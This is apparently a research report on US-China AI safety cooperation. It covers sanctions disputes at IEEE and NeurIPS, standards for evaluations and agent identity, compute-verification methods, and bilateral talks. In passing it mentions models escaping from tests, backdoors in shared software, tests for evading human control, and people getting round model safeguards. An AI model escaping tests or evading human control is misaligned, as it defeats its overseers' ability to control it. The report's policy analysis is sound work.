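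Anonymity may be why companies cooperate, but it makes the offer less useful to foreigners, because a foreign laboratory can't check a Chinese finding without knowing which model to run. When the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they named the model and published scores, so outsiders could at least compare the results with their own.

Chinese authorities have started to build a national safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark covers problems such as data leaks and false statements that models present as fact. Companies everywhere have these problems, so rivals could compare results on them fairly easily. But if the network and the Chinese authorities each finish their own methods first, they will later have to reconcile tests they designed separately.

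Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised generally wanted independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes. Universities and private laboratories might find it easier than a government institute would to accept CAICT's invitation, but they would still have to comply with sanctions law, which has already caused trouble at forums with no government members.

### Sanctions lists and peer review

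Before a conference or journal publishes a paper, other researchers in the field review it. They should judge the work regardless of the author's employer or nationality. Twice in seven years, organisers based in the United States have interfered with this process because they thought American law required it.

| | IEEE, 2019 | NeurIPS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American list | Commerce Department's Entity List | First a broad Treasury search tool, then the narrower list of Specially Designated Nationals |
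| Original restriction | Huawei employees could not edit or review papers | Sanctioned institutions could not submit papers |
| Time to correction | 11 days | 4 days |
| Chinese response | Computer society announced a suspension of some cooperation | Computer society called for a boycott, science association withdrew funding and recognition |
| What remained closed | Private technical discussions | Submissions from listed parties and their affiliates |

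The first case began on 16 May 2019, when the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods, software and technical information. IEEE, a professional association of engineers that sponsors more than 1,800 conferences and events a year, responded on 22 May by barring Huawei employees from editing and reviewing papers. Chinese academics protested, and the China Computer Federation, a professional society for computer scientists, said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE asked the Commerce Department for clarification and then dropped the restriction, according to Sixth Tone's *IEEE Walks Back Restrictions on Huawei-Affiliated Scientists* (2019).

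The organisers' caution was understandable. In its revised statement of 2 June, IEEE (2019) explained that even an email or a conversation can count as an export, and that violations can lead to large fines or prison. IEEE is a New York corporation, so these rules apply to its activities in every country. An organisation may end up in court if it is too lenient, but it offends some of its members if it is too strict.

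The corrected policy depended on an exemption for information that anyone can obtain. Huawei employees could speak at public conferences, publish papers, and work as editors and reviewers. In a set of answers for members, IEEE (2019) defined an "open" meeting by three tests:

- Any fee is reasonably related to the cost of the meeting.
- The organisers intend that all interested and technically qualified people can attend.
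- Attendees may take notes.

Huawei employees could sit on leadership committees and vote on budgets or elections, but they had to stay out of closed technical discussions. Huawei could still sponsor conferences, because the law restricted sharing American knowledge with the company but did not restrict its payments to IEEE.

The second case involved the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main places where AI researchers publish. Google's researchers presented the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, there in 2017, and the conference received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025. On 23 March 2026 its organisers released a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a Treasury search tool that covered many more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The policy effectively excluded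 companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

The reaction was quick and came from several countries. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that on 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused, although she had no ties to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes the American neuroscientist Anthony Zador as saying the original wording would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

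The organisers apologised on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It changed the link and reworded the policy, which it described as consistent with its past practice and that of other large computing societies.

A much narrower restriction remains. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference cannot accept work from Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations with whom Americans generally may not do business, or from anyone it "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with one. Volunteers therefore have to decide what counts as an affiliation. The page also places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury, a small mistake that shows sanctions are far outside the organisers' expertise.

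### Did NeurIPS recover?

The corrected policy did not satisfy the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies. CAST had accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*) and had stopped accepting funding applications from members who wanted to attend. It also refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST had not changed its position after the apology, and that the dispute had strengthened the case in China for a research system independent of the United States.

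CAST's first reaction was fair, since the original policy singled out Chinese companies on the basis of an American list. Its refusal to count the papers after the correction is harder to defend on scientific grounds, because the organisers' link to the wrong web page did not affect the quality of the research. Chinese researchers lose the most from this refusal. The American rule restricted who could take part, and CAST responded by restricting how people could use the results.

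Ordinary cooperation appears to have survived. The organising committee for the 2026 conference includes a researcher from Peking University and another from the Chinese company Ant Group. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris.

IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, gives some idea of how Chinese researchers respond to official disapproval. The China Computer Federation had lowered the conference's ranking, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to the 2026 meeting than anyone else, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending. NeurIPS may still lose more Chinese authors than IJCAI did, because refusing to count papers at all is a harsher penalty than lowering a conference's ranking.

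Some critics wanted the NeurIPS Foundation to move out of American jurisdiction. Holding the main meeting in Australia does not achieve this, because the foundation remains subject to American law. Moving the foundation would give the organisers more freedom, though its American reviewers and editors would still have to obey US sanctions wherever they worked. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested that organisers should at least tell people whether they had asked the Treasury for exemptions.

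Asking officials to relax a restriction can work. In 2004 the same Treasury office reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so IEEE's journals could keep reviewing and copy-editing work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Caixin Global reports that substantial rewriting or co-authorship with a sanctioned party could still count as a prohibited service. In both 2004 and 2019, American officials were less restrictive than scientists had first feared.

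### Who writes the standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification, for example of how to test a product or make two systems work together. Most are voluntary, but companies come under pressure to follow them when a regulator refers to them or a large customer insists on them. A company whose own method becomes the standard can comply sooner than its competitors, and may earn royalties if it holds patents on the method. The company's home government gains too, because foreign companies have to adapt to technology that domestic industry already uses.

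Membership rules can openly allow these interests into technical forums. In some IEEE standards groups, people take part as individuals, while in others the members are companies. IEEE explained in 2019 that in the company-based groups, a parent company can take over a subsidiary's membership and direct its vote. IEEE therefore treated the employee of an unlisted subsidiary as a representative of the listed parent. Such engineers may be excellent, but they are not taking part as independent scientists.

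States can also write political aims into the text of a standard. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research which found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Testing whether a chatbot gives "safe" answers could then include testing whether it repeats the government's position. If a foreign regulator adopted such a standard just to test chatbots cheaply, it could end up importing part of China's censorship.

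The problem is greatest for standards about what an AI system may tell people and much smaller for standards about how to organise a benchmark, where international work has continued. In March 2025, a month after the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement, the ITU approved a standard on benchmarks for foundation models (ITU, *Assessment criteria for foundation models*, 2025). In December it approved a more general standard on assessing these models, which lists links with IEEE and with the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two other international standards bodies (ITU, *Assessment criteria for foundation models: General*).

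People from the two sides also still meet. In May 2026 the Chinese-run World Internet Conference (2026) hosted a symposium where an expert from the British Standards Institution took part alongside Baidu, Lenovo, SenseTime and other Chinese companies. The conference's standards committee planned to build on the discussion at the ITU's summit in July. By then seven standards organisations, including the ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE, were contributing to a shared database of AI standards, according to ITU's *AI for Good 2026* (2026).

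This shows that committees still meet and approve texts. It is weaker evidence that the texts affect safety, because a developer can ignore an ITU standard on benchmarks without breaking any law. Engineers may also have avoided political interference partly because little depended on what they wrote. Governments would have much more reason to fight over a standard that decided whether a Chinese model could enter the American market.

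### Identity cards for AI agents

AI agents may soon become the subject of such a fight. An agent that books a flight or moves money has to interact with software that other companies run, often in other countries. The systems need a common way to exchange requests, and each must be able to identify whose agent it is dealing with. If an agent does damage, investigators will want to trace the agent to a person or company.

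Three initiatives on this subject appeared within two weeks in July 2026:

- On 9 July the ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trusted identity for people and AI agents, which will also consider how to keep agents accountable throughout their use.
- On 17 July the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a global initiative on "mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability" between agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration and other parties proposed Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust* (2026).
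- On 23 July Chinese state television reported the release of seven national standards for connecting agents, as recounted in 网信产业动态周报 ("Cyber Industry Weekly", 2026), a digest from a Chinese engineering centre for industrial cybersecurity.

The Chinese standards cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and descriptions of what an agent can do, as well as how agents find one another, interact, and use tools. They are guidance, so Chinese companies do not have to follow them. Chinese media nevertheless described them as giving AI an identity card.

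American companies have already published open protocols for parts of the same job. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents exchange tasks. If the two countries' systems develop separately, programmers can probably write software to translate between them, as they do for other incompatible formats.

Identity would be harder to translate. Somebody has to issue the codes, check who is behind them and withdraw them after misuse, and each government is likely to want that power over agents operating in its territory. An American bank would then need a reason to trust a code issued by a Chinese registry, and a Chinese bank would need a reason to trust an American one. DigiChina said the two countries were already exchanging "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" that summer, which would make it harder for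 them to recognise each other's registries.

Separate standards are therefore a real possibility, but they are not yet in place. The Chinese proposal is at least nominally an invitation to cooperate, and the ITU's group gives both countries a place to do so before either system becomes too expensive to change. It would help if the engineers first agreed on what an identity record must contain and let governments decide who runs the registry, as the Group of Scientific Experts left accusations of cheating to states.

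### What openness protects

Chatham House's claim that scientists can depoliticise a subject is more accurate for the content of technical work than for the choice of who writes it. Hardly anyone in these disputes challenged a test result or a scientific paper. The clearest exception is China's domestic standards for generative AI, where the content is political. Even there, the benchmark for data leaks is a more promising subject for cooperation than a list of acceptable answers about Taiwan.

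How quickly each problem was fixed depended mostly on who had caused it. IEEE and NeurIPS corrected their policies within days because they had restricted more than the law required, and their members told them so. Scientists could not fix the rest through argument, because the remaining exclusions come from American law, CAST can decide for itself which papers to count, and the members of the institutes' network would have to invite China and persuade it to accept.

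Organisers can still avoid some damage. A conference is less likely to shut people out by accident if it asks a sanctions lawyer to check the exact list and explains the legal basis when it publishes a rule. A standards group can let people take part as individuals. Neither step would satisfy a government determined to keep a rival out. But the NeurIPS dispute began with a wrong link, and CAST was still using that mistake as a grievance weeks after the organisers had replaced the link.

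The legal exemption for scientific exchange depends on openness rather than on a narrow subject. Papers on how to measure a model's errors can circulate freely, but the most dangerous findings are the least likely to qualify because responsible people want to keep them private. On IEEE's reading of the law in 2019, an American who had found a new way past a model's safeguards could explain it to a Huawei engineer at a public conference, where people who might misuse it could also hear it, but not in a closed technical meeting.

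## Does joint safety research help a rival?

Export rules like those in the IEEE dispute reflect a reasonable worry that a private technical conversation can help a rival. The worry applies to safety research too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. The method makes a model both safer and more useful, so a country that taught it to a rival to improve safety would also improve the rival's products.

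In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues examined this objection separately for each kind of technical safety work and found it much stronger for some kinds than for others.

### Four risks and two precedents

They describe four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could advance AI capabilities worldwide, including dangerous ones. A state might object even if its rival gained nothing extra, because it wanted to be the only one with the new ability.
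- It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular, through the results or through knowledge and equipment shared along the way. This is a form of the relative-gains problem, and it mostly worries the country in the lead.
- It could expose sensitive information about other technology. Researchers who want to estimate what an AI-driven cyberattack would do to a country's networks need to know a lot about those networks.
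- It could give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Rivals have managed such risks before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion that could start a war. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

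The Open Skies Treaty let countries inspect each other while limiting what they could see. Its members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

Neither precedent involved much joint research. The Americans shared a design they already understood, and the flights used sensors that everyone had approved. AI safety researchers often don't know what they will find, so it is harder for them to promise that a project will reveal nothing sensitive.

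### Comparing four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas in which people had already begun or proposed cooperation. The first is verification mechanisms, which are technical procedures for checking claims about an AI system or its computing resources. The second is protocols, which are written procedures and best practices, such as company safety frameworks. The third is infrastructure, meaning the hardware and software that safety researchers use, and the fourth is evaluations, the kind of model tests that AI safety institutes run.

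| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

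They judged the first two areas easier for rivals to cooperate on than the last two, but didn't advise against cooperating on the harder ones. The differences are small. No rating is higher than moderate, and evaluations are half a step riskier than verification in three columns and equally risky in the fourth.

Bucknall and colleagues rated verification as fairly safe, and checking the computing power used in training shows why. If a developer declares how much computation went into a model, an inspector only has to confirm the number, which teaches neither side how to build a better model. The remaining risk is that an inspector inside a data centre may notice what security systems it has, or that a partner who helps design a measuring device could build in a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

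A common definition of an AI incident is a good example of a shared protocol. Suppose one government counts only events that cause damage, while the other also counts a model escaping from a test without hurting anyone. The first might then not report an escape that the second expected to hear about. Agreeing on a definition mostly means writing down what specialists in both countries already know. It would also be useful now that the United States and China have agreed to create an incident channel, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Incident reports are more sensitive, because telling a rival how a model escaped may also reveal a weakness that the rival could exploit.

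Protocols are open to the same political influence as other technical standards. Bucknall and colleagues note that world trade rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. China has used this requirement to justify making foreign companies there follow ITU standards that favour Chinese firms. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse an exception, but Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see more danger in China's diplomacy on AI rules. If they are right, "minimal" is too low a rating for any protocol that affects who can sell what.

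A shared computing cluster is the hardest of the infrastructure proposals. Some safety research needs very large models, and countries could split the cost, as they did for the International Space Station. But a cluster built to test safety methods could also train more capable models. The partners might notice if one of them misused it, which lowers the risk somewhat. The American government would still be giving Chinese researchers the computing power that its export controls are meant to deny them. Shared testing software, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, is also infrastructure but is much less sensitive.

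Tests for weapons-related knowledge pose another difficulty because they contain some of the testers' expertise. Testers need that expertise to tell a useful answer from a useless one when they check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also try to get the best possible performance out of the model, and developers may be able to use the same methods. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A good test can also show someone who wants a dangerous model whether they are making progress. Tests for biased or false statements carry little of this risk.

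### What the ratings leave out

Bucknall and colleagues weighed the risks of each area and left the benefits to later research, so a low risk rating doesn't mean a project is worth doing. The ratings are also judgements based on what each kind of work involves, not measurements of how much past projects leaked.

None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese official might consider verification riskier than they did, since it could bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings and so has an interest in showing that cooperation is safe.

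The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, has since cited the work to support a broader claim that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It tells policymakers that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what scientists learn often has "little to no competitive cost". That is a fair description of protocols. But the Singapore priorities also include studies of how much a model would help someone develop a biological weapon, and Bucknall and colleagues thought evaluations in such areas could leak sensitive knowledge.

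### How much do the two countries already share?

The added risk of a joint project depends partly on what the rival could learn anyway. American and Chinese researchers already publish a lot together, and since 2017 Americans have written more AI safety papers with Chinese co-authors than with British ones. Bucknall and colleagues, who reported this, left out 2023 and 2024 because the figures were incomplete, and counted a paper with both Chinese and British co-authors once for each country.

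Newer figures mostly cover AI as a whole. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that researchers from the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade. The latest counts suggest that joint work is growing more slowly than the field. In an analysis for WIRED, Will Knight found that 134 of 4,497 NeurIPS papers (3.0 per cent) had authors from both countries in 2024, and 141 of 5,290 (2.7 per cent) did in 2025.

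Two years of data from one conference can't establish a trend, but other evidence also suggests a decline. The Wire China quotes Marina Zhang, who studies the subject, as saying the joint share has been declining in recent years. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a similar separation across 74 technologies, using data from more than 7 million papers.

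None of these counts separates out AI safety. Research on AI bias is probably the closest subject with recent figures. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 13 joint American-Chinese papers in that field, fewer than the United States produced with Britain (29), Canada (17) or Germany (14).

Co-authorship is evidence of collaboration, but it doesn't show whether the work has helped a rival. Most of what co-authors learn is published in a paper that anyone can read, although they also pick up skills that never get written down. A Chinese developer that wants American know-how can probably get more of it by distilling a commercial model than by attending a safety workshop.

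### Verification research in 2026

Verification has attracted much new work since Bucknall and colleagues recommended it. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

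Several of the new methods check computers that a developer has already declared:

- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that measures the electric current flowing into a chip and compares it with a reference recording. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. The record is raw evidence that an inspector would still have to check.
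- Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what each computing job is for and publish the totals. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share spent on improving capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. They think the basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

The first method depends on its reference recording, so a state that tampered with the recording might pass inspection while breaking the agreement. Bucknall and colleagues worried about this kind of sabotage.

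None of the three methods covers undeclared computers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the weakest point of proposed AI agreements. They expect that inspectors could control known sites, by shutting them down if necessary. They also think inspectors could track new chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, but that hidden sites are much harder to deal with.

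A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. The cooling equipment at a site a tenth of that size looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

Whether small sites matter depends on how strict the agreement is. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable round figure, then 10,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

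| Hidden site | Can outsiders find it? | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | Probably not | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | Usually, unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | Very likely, though concealment is possible | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

A small hidden site could therefore break a strict limit within weeks but would be almost useless for breaking a loose one. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for dangerous abilities, so negotiators would have to tighten the limit over time. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

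These tools are not ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, would similarly require operators to switch chips off where checks give too little assurance, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

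Better verification would let more of the chips run. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two kinds of verification. Inspectors could check that chips only run models the agreement already permits, or check that training stays within a limit. The second is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, which might make an agreement easier for companies to accept.

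Better tools will not remove the political obstacles to verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon write that technical limits have constrained nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political. They also distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often confuse. International inspectors check that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, while parties to an arms control agreement check on each other. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the second kind out of their analysis, so they do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

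### Does the ranking still hold?

The ranking is mostly right as a ranking of risk. Much of the new verification research is public, so working on it together gives away little. Chinese and Western researchers have already written about it jointly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need testing with public authorities and industry. Siddiqui is also an author of this paper, so it isn't independent support for the ranking, but it does show that joint work is possible.

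The case for verification is also stronger than it was in 2025. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between rival countries. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In the model, a pause lasts longer if both countries do matching, verified safety research, and longer still if monitoring costs half as much. The exact durations depend on Gan's assumptions, but engineers from both countries could work on cheaper monitoring now.

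The main challenge to the ranking concerns evaluations. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that sharing ways to test for dangerous new capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, could be among the most valuable results of American-Chinese engagement. He accepts that such exchanges are delicate, but would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

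Nobody can measure safety that precisely, and a government that distrusts its rival will probably assume a less favourable ratio. Still, Sheehan is right that the benefits belong in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues reported in July 2026 that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some benchmarks related to biological and chemical misuse, and that people could consistently get round the safeguards. A rival's poor testing of such models therefore puts a country in more danger now than when Bucknall and colleagues wrote.

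The four areas are also too broad a basis for deciding which projects to approve. A joint test for biased answers is safer than a joint project on the internal design of chips, even though evaluations rank below verification. Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing when a direct technical exchange is too risky. For example, the two countries could agree on which biological dangers to test for and what result should delay a model's release, while each kept secret its test questions and its methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Most of this work would fall under protocols, the area with the lowest ratings.

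## What have official talks between the United States and China produced?

Officials would have to negotiate the agreement Sheehan suggests between Washington and Beijing on which biological dangers to test for. Since May 2024, the two governments have discussed AI mainly at six meetings: a specialist session in Geneva, a round of trade talks in New York, and four meetings between their presidents. They have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue on AI, and a channel for incidents.

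Neither government has published a signed joint text on AI from any of these meetings. Each issues its own account, so a point that both report is better supported than one that a single official mentions afterwards.

| Meeting | Reported by both sides | Reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed the risks of AI | US: concern about misuse, including by China. China: objections to American restrictions |
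| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of note |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to launch an official dialogue on AI | Nothing of note |
| New York, September 2026 | AI was on the agenda, along with trade | US: a proposal for incident alerts, with chip controls excluded |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, another round in November and an incident channel | US: agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
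| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI needs guardrails or human control | US: humans must take part in military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials held a Track 1 (government-to-government) meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

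The two delegations gave separate accounts of the meeting afterwards. The Americans had complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese had complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. They announced no joint result and no date for a second meeting.

Six months later, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their published summaries, which makes it the firmest commitment on AI that the two countries have made to each other.

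The commitment is also narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the AI that might inform that decision. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a leader with only a few minutes to respond ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision, but only because of the system's error. Neither side offered a way to check that the other was keeping its word, and it is hard to see how an outsider could.

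The promise required little new of the United States. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop", and Britain and France had joined it in a similar pledge that year. China had made no such commitment, so Xi's agreement was new. Crediting scientists or private diplomacy with the Lima statement therefore requires explaining why China's position changed.

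### A gap of 28 months

The Geneva group never met again. Biden left office two months after Lima, and the two countries did not hold another official dialogue on AI until September 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under the Trump administration.

The gap shows how much these talks depend on a few people. The Geneva meeting produced no secretariat, working group or timetable, so a new administration could let the talks lapse by doing nothing.

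In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks by launching an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. The two governments held no talks on AI in the four months after the agreement.

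### A proposal becomes an agreement in six days

On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi was due at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they met at JPMorgan's headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown Manhattan.

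Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. He presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and said greater transparency between the world's two leading AI powers was very important. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. China did not initially say whether it accepted the proposal.

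By 26 September, the White House had announced an AI dialogue with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the same three points in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

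The two accounts use different terms for the technology. The White House said that the presidents had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", by which it seems to mean AI in general, but Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence". The difference could have practical consequences, because safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could say that the model involved was not superintelligent.

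*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published the day the summit visit ended, noted that the presidents had finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its account late that night, but even then the two governments had only made matching announcements and had not signed a joint document. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which they may need if an AI incident looks like an attack.

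Still, this is the best evidence in the record for the value of negotiation. One side proposed an idea on a Sunday, and both had publicly accepted it by the following Saturday. The summit gave them a deadline, and the negotiators could speak for their presidents. A scientific dialogue could not have created a line between two governments.

American officials immediately set a limit on what might follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. An incident line between the two capitals is within that limit, but the international body that the scientists proposed in October probably would not be.

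### Why the Treasury leads

Security officials and diplomats had run the Geneva talks, whereas in New York AI was one item at the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called the New York discussion the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation arrangement and said it would continue its follow-up work within that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

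The most likely reason for the Treasury's role is practical. Bessent already had a working relationship with He Lifeng, who outranks the diplomats China sent to Geneva, and adding a subject to an existing negotiation is easier than starting a new one. The executive order of June 2026 had also given the Treasury a part in domestic AI policy.

The arrangement has a clear advantage over the Geneva format, because trade negotiators meet often and both governments have a lot to lose if they stop. However, AI safety can become a bargaining chip in a dispute about something else. When the New York talks took place, a tariff truce and China's suspension of export controls on rare earths were both due to expire on 10 November, and a negotiator who needed a concession on either might have been tempted to delay progress on AI. Finance officials also lack expertise in testing AI models and in military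 decisions, which are both among the subjects that Bessent has since described.

### Why chips stayed out

Greer said the New York talks excluded American export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. Stanciuc points out that this is the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

Excluding chips from the talks makes sense from the American side. If the talks covered chips, China could ask for them in return for each step on safety, and the United States would be trading away its main advantage in AI for promises it could not easily check. Chinese officials raised the chip restrictions in Geneva and that meeting produced nothing, whereas the talks that left chips out produced an incident channel. This is slight evidence for keeping the subjects apart, but much else had changed between the two, including both delegations and the AI models themselves.

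China was willing to talk on these terms but kept criticizing US export restrictions. On 12 November an editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), Washington tightened its chip restrictions again just before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Keeping chips off the agenda doesn't stop the dispute from affecting how much each side trusts the other's motives.

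### From the November speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November, at a New York dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organisation, Bessent set out his hopes for the next meeting. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He warned that their interests would not always coincide.

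The exchange of testing methods would have been the most useful result for safety researchers, but it was only an American expectation. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), he called in general terms for cooperation in trade, science and culture and for careful handling of differences.

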